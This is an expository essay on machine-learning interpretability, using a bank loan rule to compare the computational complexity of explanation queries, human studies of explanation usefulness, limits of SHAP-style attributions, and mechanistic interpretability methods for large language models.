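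*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that, for generalised additive models, which replace each weight of a linear model with a curve, Shapley values are tractable for the score but #P-complete for the decision when each input has a few possible values. For decisions, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) lists the Shapley query as tractable for a single tree but #P-complete for a single linear model.

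### Realistic applicants and combined models

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other values, including combinations that never occur. Applicant A's stable income isn't a sufficient reason by itself, because someone with a stable income but no job, a past default and no savings would be refused. But if nobody with a stable income ever has both no job and a past default, the income alone is enough for all realistic applicants.

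*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies queries restricted to realistic inputs, which a second model, called a detector, separates from the rest. If the detector is a neural network, the queries become as hard for a tree or a linear model as they are for a network. Finding the minimum change becomes NP-complete, finding the minimum sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and counting becomes #P-complete. A bank with a simple loan rule could therefore lose the rule's computational advantage by asking only about realistic applicants. This matters most for inputs such as images, where describing what is realistic can be harder than classifying the image, but with five yes/no questions, the bank could list the impossible combinations by hand.

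The detector can also be the same kind of model as the one that makes the decision. A tree and a tree detector can be merged into a single decision diagram, so finding the minimum change remains tractable. With a linear model and a linear detector, the problem becomes NP-complete, because one can require a total of at least T and the other a total of at most T, which together require exactly T. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

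An ensemble is a group of models that decides by majority or weighted vote. Bassan and colleagues show that two linear models are enough to make it intractable to find a minimum change or check a sufficient reason. For trees, the number of models matters much more. A computer can go through all one million combinations of leaves for three trees with 100 leaves each, but 100 such trees have 10²⁰⁰ combinations. If the number of trees is fixed, four of the five queries in the study remain tractable. The exception is finding a minimum sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. Even for that query, five trees are easier than five linear models, whereas a single tree is harder than a single linear model.

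They recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Someone who judged interpretability by the size of each tree might choose the opposite.

### Reasons that usually hold

Many people would accept a reason that nearly always settles the decision. B's unstable income alone leads to refusal in 13 of the 16 possible cases, or 81%. If 80% is good enough, the bank can leave out the past default.

These looser reasons are shorter but can be harder to find. Adding B's steady job to the unstable income lowers the share of refusals from 81% to 63%, because the job counts in B's favour. Since adding a true fact can make a reason weaker, a method that drops one fact at a time may stop too soon. For trees, even finding such a reason with no superfluous facts is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) proves that a computer can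 efficiently find approximately the shortest such reason for a linear model, and suggests that linear models may be easier to explain than trees in this respect.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) bring many of these queries into one framework. Each query is a search for a small set of features that meets a required threshold, such as an 80% chance of the same decision. They show that if this chance is averaged over all applicants, adding a feature to the set never lowers it, so such a set can be found by dropping one feature at a time. When the average covers a fixed set of recorded cases, this method is fast for any model that is fast to run, including a neural network. Finding such a set for one particular applicant remains NP-hard for neural networks and for ensembles of trees.

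This helps an auditor who wants to know which features usually matter in a large network, but it helps B much less, because a feature that matters on average may have made no difference to B.

### A partial ranking

We could call one class of models more interpretable than another if every query is at least as easy to answer for the first class and some queries are easier. Trees and linear models would then both rank above neural networks, but neither would rank above the other. This ordering is partial, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked.

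These results are strong evidence against a single scale of interpretability. They are weaker evidence against the view that interpretability is a property of the model, because each result is a mathematical fact about a class of models and a query, regardless of who is asking. A defender of that view could accept the partial ranking and say that a model has many kinds of interpretability, one for each query. That position would be close to the view that interpretability depends on the question, and most of the remaining disagreement would be about what to call "interpretability".

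To rank trees against linear models, someone has to decide which queries matter and how much. A bank that wants the shortest possible reason for each refusal might prefer a linear model, and a regulator who wants to know how many kinds of applicant the rule excludes might prefer a tree. Counting which model does better on more queries can't settle the ranking, because researchers chose the queries. Barceló and colleagues regard this dependence on particular queries as a limitation. *ExplAIner* (2026) offers a formal language in which users can write their own queries about yes/no models, much as they would query a database. Queries can become harder to answer as such a language becomes more expressive.

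### Hard in the worst case

These classifications describe the worst case, so a problem can be NP-complete even if most cases people meet in practice are easy. The results also describe whole classes of models, so they don't imply that every neural network is harder to explain than every tree. For example, a network with five yes/no inputs has only 32 input combinations to check.

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, look for properties that make a problem easier, such as a small number of rules or a short explanation. Short explanations matter especially for loans, because a notice with 20 reasons would be little use to an applicant. In a decision tree with 50 features, there are 20,875 ways to choose one, two or three of them. A computer can check each choice quickly and so find out whether any of them is a sufficient reason. For a large neural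 network, even a single check may be intractable.

Ordyniak and colleagues write that "A model is not just interpretable or not". They also find differences among models usually grouped together as inherently interpretable. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules with a default outcome, and some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for decision trees. To see whether a tree ever refuses anyone, we only have to look for a leaf labelled "refuse". To check this for a decision set that approves anyone who satisfies at least one rule, we have to find a set of answers that satisfies none of the rules, which can require a long search.

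### Beyond yes and no

Many of the results for trees and neural networks carry over from yes/no inputs to numerical ones, such as incomes and dates, but additive models are more sensitive to the type of input. Bassan and colleagues find that if the curves in an additive model are small neural networks, finding the minimum change is tractable when each input has a few possible values and NP-complete when inputs can be any number in a range. If the model uses smooth curves called splines, it is tractable in both cases.

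Deciding whether an input ever matters shows the opposite pattern. It is coNP-complete for additive models whose inputs have a few possible values, but tractable for spline models with continuous inputs. In the earlier example, the guarantor's single point could be irrelevant because the other points added up only to even numbers. When the other inputs vary continuously along smooth curves, their total can't skip values this way. So the kind of data can change how hard a question is, even if the question and the general form of the model stay the same.

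### Computing an answer and understanding it

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and Bassan and colleagues distinguish "computational interpretability" from human understanding. A model can be computationally interpretable but hard for people to understand, or the reverse.

A computer can easily answer some questions about models too complex for any person to follow. Computing the output for a given input is tractable for trees, linear models and neural networks. Complexity classes therefore can't express the difference in simulatability between the five-question loan rule and a network with a billion weights. Similarly, if a linear rule has 5,000 questions worth one point each and approves anyone with at least 2,500 points, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for an approval, but that reason will list 2,500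 answers.

An answer that takes a lot of computation may still be easy to understand. "The bank refused B because of an unstable income and a past default" is equally clear whether the bank found the reason by adding five numbers or by running a computer for a year. A bank can use complexity results to judge which answers it can expect to compute reliably as its models grow, but it needs experiments with people to find out whether applicants understand those answers.

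## Whether an explanation that helps with one task helps with another

If interpretability were a single property, anything that improved it should help people with many tasks. A bank, for example, could check that applicants can predict its decisions and then assume that they can also spot its mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people a model or an explanation and measuring how well they do at several tasks.

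### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one, so almost nothing differed except the presentation.

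In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the real one, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers measured three abilities separately. Simulation error was the gap between the guess and the model's prediction. Reliance was how close people's own estimates came to the prediction on ten of the twelve apartments, which were ordinary. Error detection was how far people moved away from the prediction on the other two, which were unusual and which the model overpriced. One of these had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom.

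People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting it. But they relied on it no more than other people relied on the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though following it would have given them better estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. Seeing the weights therefore helped with one task and hurt on another. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model than every other group, including those who saw no weights.

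However, catching mistakes requires knowing something about apartments as well as understanding the model. Someone can know that the model adds $1.05 million for three bathrooms and still think this is a fair price. Tasks that are only about the model make for a fairer comparison.

### Predicting an output and predicting a change

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, used two tasks of this kind. They asked 1,000 people to work out the yes/no output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network for a given input. Participants then had to give each model's output after a small change to the input. For the regression and the network, they could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Random guessing would be right half the time. The analysis covered the 930 people who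 passed an attention check and said they had tried.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The models rank in the same order on both tasks, as we would expect if interpretability is a single property. Individual answers also fit this view. Of the people who got the first answer right for the logistic regression, 72% also got the second right. Many of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses, which lowers this figure. If everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, we would expect 71% even if everyone who could do the first task could also do the second.

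The experiment is still a weak test, because both tasks involve running the same model and people who are good at arithmetic will do better at both. The choice of task also affected what the researchers could conclude, since the logistic regression was significantly easier than the network only on the changed inputs, where people's answers about the network were no better than chance.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations rather than models. They asked students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict how neural networks would classify film reviews and records of people's incomes, and collected 2,166 responses. In the forward task, the students studied examples and then predicted the outputs for new inputs. In the counterfactual task, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input.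 They did each task first without explanations and then with them, so the researchers could measure how much the explanations helped.

One kind of explanation, called a prototype, showed students the known case that the network treated as most similar to the input. Prototypes raised accuracy by a significant 9.5 percentage points on the counterfactual task and lowered it by an insignificant 2.6 points on the forward task. These results don't establish that prototypes help with one task and not the other. Each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so if the two results are independent, the 12-point difference between them has a margin of about 13 and could be chance. Hase and Bansal also advise caution because of these wide margins. They found no evidence that the explanations students rated highly were the ones that helped them.

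One of their failures shows more clearly how an explanation can suit one question and not another. A network had classified a film review as positive, and the explanation was that reviews like it containing the word "bittersweet" are very likely to be classified as positive. An altered version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made some other changes, and the network classified it as negative. The rule explained the original output but did not cover reviews without the word, so even a careful reader could not have used it to predict the new classification.

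### Experiments since 2025

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues (2025) tested 271 people on a system that recommends restaurants to groups. Participants had to predict recommendations, pick changes that would alter them, and identify wrong ones. The explanations, with or without a chart, did not improve the combined score. People did score higher with some ways of combining the group's ratings than with others. After a further analysis, Waterschoot and colleagues recommend looking at each task separately, since a single score can hide differences between tasks.

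In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) make the closest recent comparison of explanation formats. They trained neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they are edible. They explained each network with a simpler model that imitated it, either a decision tree ("rules") or a linear model ("weights"). Each of 340 participants predicted the network's output 40 times, and 40 times tried to reverse it by changing one attribute. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

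For mushrooms, people who could see the rules predicted 79% of outputs correctly, compared with 66% for people who could see the weights. But the rules gave them no significant advantage in reversing outputs. For wine, weights were better on both tasks. People working from memory predicted 72% of outputs correctly with weights and 64% with rules, and they reversed 44% of outputs with weights and 27% with rules.

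Neither format was significantly better at one task and worse at the other for the same data, so the results don't show the kind of reversal that Barceló and colleagues proved for computers. They do show that a format with a 13-point advantage for predicting outputs may not have an advantage for changing them. Which format was better also depended on the data.

People may even apply an explanation where it doesn't hold. In a small study in *Transferable XAI* (2026), 16 students learned how one system made predictions and then had to understand a second system in a different domain. Some factors had opposite effects in the two systems. Students who had no explanation of the second system tended to assume what they had learned about the first still applied.

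### How LIME and SHAP work

Many explanations of single outputs are feature attributions, which score each input feature by its contribution to the output. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for calculating these scores.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, fits a small linear model to the complicated model's outputs for them, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income records but only 1 point on the film reviews.

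SHAP uses Shapley values as the scores. To calculate them, it needs a baseline, usually a sample of the training data, which represents what we would expect before learning anything about the case. The scores then satisfy an equation known as completeness:

sum of the scores = output for this case − average output for the baseline

Applicant B's Shapley values, for example, add up to −0.5, which is B's 4 points minus the average of 4.5. SHAP also satisfies linearity. If a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends only on its own effect.

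Someone who reads in a SHAP explanation that income contributed 10 points may want to know whether a higher income would help. They can't tell that from completeness, even though SHAP's properties make it seem like a principled way to divide up an output.

### Two rules with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that complete and linear attributions can be useless for such questions. A case with a single input shows why. Suppose two banks score applicants by monthly income alone, with straight lines between the points in this table:

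| Monthly income | First bank's score | Second bank's score |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| $2,500 | 55 | 65 |
| $3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| $3,500 | 65 | 55 |
| $5,000 | 60 | 60 |

An applicant earns $3,000 and scores 60 at both banks. Suppose half of the people in the baseline earn $1,000 and half earn $5,000. The average baseline score is then 50 at both banks, so completeness requires both to give the applicant's income an attribution of +10. But if the applicant earned $500 more, the score would rise by 5 at the first bank and fall by 5 at the second, and no one could tell from the attribution whether it would rise or fall.

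The attribution can also change while the effect of a higher income on the applicant stays the same. If the first bank gave people with $1,000 a score of 80 instead of 40, the baseline average would be 70 and the attribution would change to −10. The rule for incomes near $3,000 would be the same, so a higher income would still help the applicant.

The general theorem has two main assumptions. The input must be able to vary over a range, and the baseline must include cases outside the part of the range that the question is about. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks usually are. Then for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with an input. In the worst case:

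chance of being right when it rises + chance of being right when it falls ≤ 1

Tossing a coin does equally well, since it is right half the time in each case.

This applies to practical questions about recourse, such as whether an applicant should raise or lower some input to get a better score, and about whether a model depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results. In general, an attribution of zero doesn't imply that an input has no effect.

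The theorem doesn't apply to every model or method. For a linear model, an input's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the gap between its value and the baseline average. Someone who knows that gap can work out the weight, unless the gap is zero. The model's slope at a point reliably describes very small changes, although SHAP can fail even for those. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME is not a complete and linear method.

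Like the complexity results, the theorem describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, on neural networks they had trained on eight standard datasets. Both methods performed close to random guessing on both practical questions in almost every test. LIME and methods based on slopes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The networks were small by current standards, but the results suggest that the problem extends beyond specially constructed functions.

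### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether income matters near $3,000, a bank can try random incomes in that range and see whether the score changes. If a tenth of those incomes would change the score, each trial has a 90% chance of missing the effect, and 22 trials have about a 10% chance (0.9²²) of all missing it. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. In one of their examples, which involves 10 pixels of a watermark, a 90% chance of detecting a small effect requires about 20,000 runs.

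*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for giving only negative results and no clear way forward. This is somewhat unfair, since running the model repeatedly is a way forward, but they don't offer a better kind of attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features. It also proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated.

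Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that interpretability research frequently confuses questions about a model with the questions scientists often have about the world. In their example, a researcher uses a network to predict students' mathematics grades from facts such as their grades in Portuguese. If she changes only the Portuguese grade and runs the network again, she learns how the network responds. She may not learn how language and mathematics skills are related, especially if no real student has the combination of facts she entered. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend starting from the question about students and designing an analysis to answer it.

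### Poor displays and untrained users

Someone who thinks interpretability is a single property can reply that the experiments measured the effects of display and training instead. Perhaps a model that is easy to understand would help with every task if researchers displayed it well and taught people to use it.

The best evidence for this comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. They suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange apartments. In their fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who couldn't, but the difference was not significant among those who saw the warning. The disadvantage had also disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every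 price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call interpretability "a latent property" because it affects what people can do but can't be measured directly.

The reply is also right that these experiments varied the presentation much more than the function. If interpretability belongs to the function, it was nearly the same in every group. But with the warning, people who saw the weights improved only enough to match the others, when we might expect them to do better if understanding a model helped people catch its mistakes. Perhaps they knew too little about apartments, but then no improvement in the model's interpretability would have been enough.

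*Rules or Weights?* gives the reply mixed support. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer simulation of how people use explanations. On the wine data, simulated users who learned how each attribute affected the output were right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for those who did approximate arithmetic with the same weights. This suggests that some people did badly because of how they used the explanation, and that a tutorial could help. But the real participants had already done a tutorial and passed a comprehension test, which another 300 people failed.

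Their simulation also showed that the explanations were accurate enough for predicting the networks' outputs but not for changing them, a problem no tutorial could fix. The simpler models agreed with the networks on 90% of the original cases but put the boundary between the two outputs in a different place. Someone could follow the wine rules perfectly, change an attribute just enough to cross the tree's boundary, and find that the network's output stayed the same.

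A clearer presentation may not help much if an explanation lacks the right information. In an experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models predicted whether an output would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to the input. They were right 53% of the time with SHAP scores and 58% with SHAP scores and a written account, which was not a significant improvement. People might respond differently to the written account, but no amount of training would let them tell from the +10 in the example of the two banks which way the score would move.

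### A study that could separate the two readings

To find out whether mixed results come from poor displays and training or from differences between questions, researchers would have to vary the display and the training as well as the task. They could show a loan rule with six or seven questions to some people as a tree and to others as a points table. Half of each group would get brief instructions, and the other half would practise until they could reliably read their display, for example by finding the output for any applicant. Everyone would then do two further tasks in random order: working out what share of possible applicants the rule accepts, and finding the smallest set of facts that settles a given decision.

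The tree and the table express the same rule, and each contains all the information needed for both tasks. If poor displays and training explain the mixed results, one format should be better for both tasks once people have practised. If interpretability depends on the question, the tree should be better for counting and the table for finding short reasons, as the complexity results suggest, and this should still hold after practice. A large advantage for the tree on one task and a small one on the other wouldn't show that interpretability depends on the question, because one task may just be harder, or so easy that nearly everyone gets it right.

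For explanations that leave something out, the researchers should also calculate the best score anyone could get from the explanation alone. For the two banks, that would be 50%. A better display can't help people who already reach that score, but if they fall far short of it, the display or the training could be the problem.

Some existing studies use parts of this design. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave four groups the same kind of heatmap but varied how well it matched the true reason for the output, from 100% down to 55%. Participants' only task was to predict outputs, though they also gave ratings and comments in a survey at the end. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares different sets of counterfactual questions, using both people and language models as judges. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*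 (2026) replaces people with a second model trained to predict the first. This second model could help estimate how much useful information an explanation contains, but it can't show whether a display would overwhelm a person.

The study would also need many participants, because a difference between two gains is harder to measure than either gain alone. Hase and Bansal's comparison of prototypes on the two tasks used 415 responses and had a margin of error of about 13 points. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many responses.

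## What full access to a large language model does and does not reveal

Suppose the bank replaces its five-question rule with a large language model that reads each application as text and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The bank's analysts can look up every weight and save every number the model calculates when making a decision. The model refuses B, and the analysts want to know why.

Full access to a large language model makes it possible to record every calculation the model performs on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this record is a formal proof that the input leads to the output. They call it the "straightforward explanation" but don't think it is usually a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A model with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications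 for each fragment of text, so someone reading one multiplication per second would need about 32 years to get through a single fragment.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers in this position to a physicist who can measure and move every atom. The researchers can inspect every part of the calculation, but they lack a shorter description of it that would let them answer B's question.

The decision also depends on software that access to the model does not reveal. This software chooses words from the probabilities that the model outputs, and it may supply instructions, run other programs or combine several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explaining the model alone may not be enough to explain how such a system behaves.

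### From recorded activations to a tested claim

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a neural network by identifying the computations inside it.

The analysts first run the model on thousands of applications and record its activations, the numbers its units output as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one applicant to the next.

They then propose a feature or a circuit. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to some property of the input, such as a past default. A circuit is a part of the network, made up of some of its units and connections, that can produce the behaviour in question. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so the analysts usually have to look for patterns spread across many units. One method, called probing, trains a simple classifier to predict from a layer's activations whether the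 applicant has defaulted. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, doesn't need applications labelled in advance. It learns a long list of patterns and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them, by minimising the following sum:

average squared error in rebuilding the activations + λ × total strength of the patterns used

A larger λ makes fewer patterns active at once. The analysts, or another language model, then look at the texts that activate a pattern and name it.

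The analysts can then intervene by setting some activations to zero (ablation), replacing them with activations from a different run (activation patching), or pushing them in a chosen direction (steering).

Finally, they compare the result with a prediction. Suppose they think a certain feature represents a past default and that the model treats defaults much as the old rule did. Then replacing the feature's value in B's run with its value from an otherwise identical application with a clean record should turn the refusal into an approval. Swapping values between two applicants with clean records should change nothing. If either prediction fails, they have to revise their proposal.

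Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information. Some change to the activations must also make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. A successful probe shows only that the activations meet the first condition.

### Which evidence supports which claim

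Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the evidence in such studies with a hierarchy developed by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. Observation reveals what goes together, and intervention reveals what happens when someone makes a change. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Each kind of claim needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence from a lower level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Applied to the bank's model, the hierarchy looks like this:

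| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a probe predicts past defaults from a layer's activations | Information about defaults can be read from this layer | The model uses this information |
| Intervention: patching the layer changes the share of applications refused | Changing this layer affects decisions on applications like these | This layer is the only mechanism, or matters for other kinds of application |
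| Counterfactual: in B's run, different activations would have led to approval | This change would have got B the loan | The same change would work for other applicants |

BERT, an older language model, apparently made little use of some of the information in its activations. A probe could predict each word's part of speech from those activations with more than 97% accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words about as well as before.

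Analysts can infer too much from even a successful intervention. Suppose the bank's model contains two separate pathways, either of which is enough to produce a refusal. If the analysts activate one of them in an approved application, the model refuses the application, so that pathway is sufficient. With only this test, they might conclude that they had found the only mechanism. If they delete the same pathway in B's run, the other one still produces the refusal, so the deleted pathway isn't necessary. Analysts who ran only the deletion test might conclude that the pathway did nothing.

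Joshi and colleagues think researchers seldom have the evidence for counterfactual claims, because such claims require a model of what stays fixed when one thing changes. They consider a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In their view, patching alone doesn't show whether the model would have output "Rome" if its fifth layer had held the activations it has for a sentence about the Colosseum.

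That seems too strict where researchers have full access. They have the input, the weights and a record of any random choices, so they can hold these fixed, swap the activations and look at the output. The difficulty returns when they describe the swap in words. The two buildings differ in age and shape as well as location, and the swapped activations may carry all of these differences. An output of "Rome" would show what those particular activations do in that run, but not that the layer holds only the location.

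In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had a language model classify 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% used wording that could suggest more than the method had established, such as "encodes" for a result obtained by probing. This figure is uncertain because it drops to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count against a paper, and because seven language models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. Joshi and colleagues also warn against reading the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

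### The Jacobian lens

A July 2026 study of Claude, Anthropic's language model, shows how specific the question behind a method can be. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, named after the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output of a function changes with each input. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the activation is likely to lead the model to put into words.

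Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations they found work like the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain. The theory holds that a small part of the brain's activity is available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing is automatic and inaccessible. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe the reported workspace as lying within a band of the model's intermediate layers. They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers on the Gurnee study, which changed partly in response.

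The lens shows which words an internal pattern makes the model more likely to produce, averaged over many contexts. Suppose the analysts apply it while the bank's model reads B's application, and it picks out the word "default". They learn that the model has an active pattern that tends to make it mention defaults.

The analysts don't yet know whether the default led to the refusal. A pattern could make the model likely to mention a default, even in its stated reasons, without affecting the decision. To find out, they would have to change the pattern in B's run and see whether the decision changed.

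The average effect may also be in the opposite direction from the effect in B's case. If a pattern makes the word "default" 10 percentage points more likely in 80% of contexts and 10 points less likely in the other 20%, its average effect is an increase of 6 points, but B's application may be among the 20%.

The lens reading also does not show how the model arrived at the pattern, or what the activations that never lead to words are doing. If the decision depends on those activations, a tool designed to find what the model can put into words may miss it. Whether the model has experiences is a separate question. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, concludes that the study does not answer it.

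### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often write as if a behaviour had only one correct mechanistic explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria for explanations guarantee this. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one set of parameters. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria.

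They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. One of them computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR in steps:

| Inputs | At least one | Both | First only | Second only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

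One algorithm works out whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then outputs 1 if at least one is true but not both. Another works out whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either is the case. As with the two ways of working out 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the outputs don't show which algorithm a network uses, if it uses either.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two middle layers of three units each until it computed XOR perfectly. The network has two inputs, one output and 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep.

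Researchers tried two strategies used on large models on a network with four possible inputs. The first strategy looks for a circuit and then interprets it. Its criterion is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the whole network's, so one mistake means an error of 0.25. Many different circuits had an error of zero. For each one, several ways of assigning logical steps to its units also fitted the units' activations.

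The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that carries it out. To test a match, researchers replace the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's intermediate values with activations from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, on the input 1, 1 the first algorithm has "at least one" and "both" equal to 1, and outputs 0. If researchers replace the value of "both" with the 0 from the input 0, 0, the output should become 1. A perfect score means that every such swap has the predicted result. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and each achieved a perfect score in more than one place.

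Interventions rule out some explanations that recordings can't. In the second XOR algorithm, "first only" and "second only" are never both 1, so no recording could show whether the last step checks that at least one of them is 1 or that exactly one is. An investigator can find out by forcing both values to 1. But several explanations of the XOR network remained even after the swaps.

The conflicting explanations in this result appear to answer the same question. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and the same way of simplifying the network, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. So analysts who ask which algorithm the bank's model uses may get several answers that pass every test.

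Someone who believes a network has a single structure can answer that some of these explanations may be true together. If two circuits can each compute XOR, perhaps the network contains both, and the complete explanation should mention both. This answer works for circuits in different places, but less well when one circuit has two interpretations, since both are descriptions of what the same units compute.

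The networks Méloux and colleagues studied were tiny, and a large model trained on real data may have fewer alternative explanations, or many more. Nobody can check this by listing every candidate, because there are about 10³⁰¹ ways to select a circuit from just 1,000 units. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept one that predicts behaviour or helps people change it. Those who want uniqueness would need stricter criteria, or several different kinds of test for the same explanation.

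### Whether a network contains its own explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a definite structure to find. In their view, a network that does well on new cases must have learned regularities from its training data, so its internal computations implicitly explain its outputs. They call the ideal statement of these computations the model's "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the network's activations layer by layer. The two XOR algorithms are behaviourally faithful to any network that computes XOR, but their steps differ.

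On one definition, mechanistic interpretability is the search for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanation must be about the model and not the surrounding system, refer to things that really exist in the model, trace the causal steps that lead to the output, and be falsifiable.

They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, by adapting the well-known argument that scientific theories' many successful predictions would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Likewise, it would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation that predicts a network's activations at every layer had little to do with how the network works.

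This is a good reason to believe that a successful explanation has captured something real, but a weaker reason to believe that no other explanation would succeed equally well. In the XOR network, others did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that matching every layer is a stricter test than the ones Méloux and colleagues used. But a copy of the whole network would pass even the strictest version perfectly, as would the 32-year record of multiplications, so something other than faithfulness has to determine how much an explanation may leave out.

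People may also be unable to understand the structure even if it exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that no human could understand. They conjecture that such concepts are rare or absent, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi haven't yet defined which systems the principle covers or how to measure "most", and they offer no argument that the principle is true. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the weak form is false.

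The strong form concerns what people could understand with enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids, so it can be true even if B cannot follow the explanation of a refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. An explanation that grew with the square root of that number would meet this condition, but it could still have about 32,000 parts for a model with a billion parameters.

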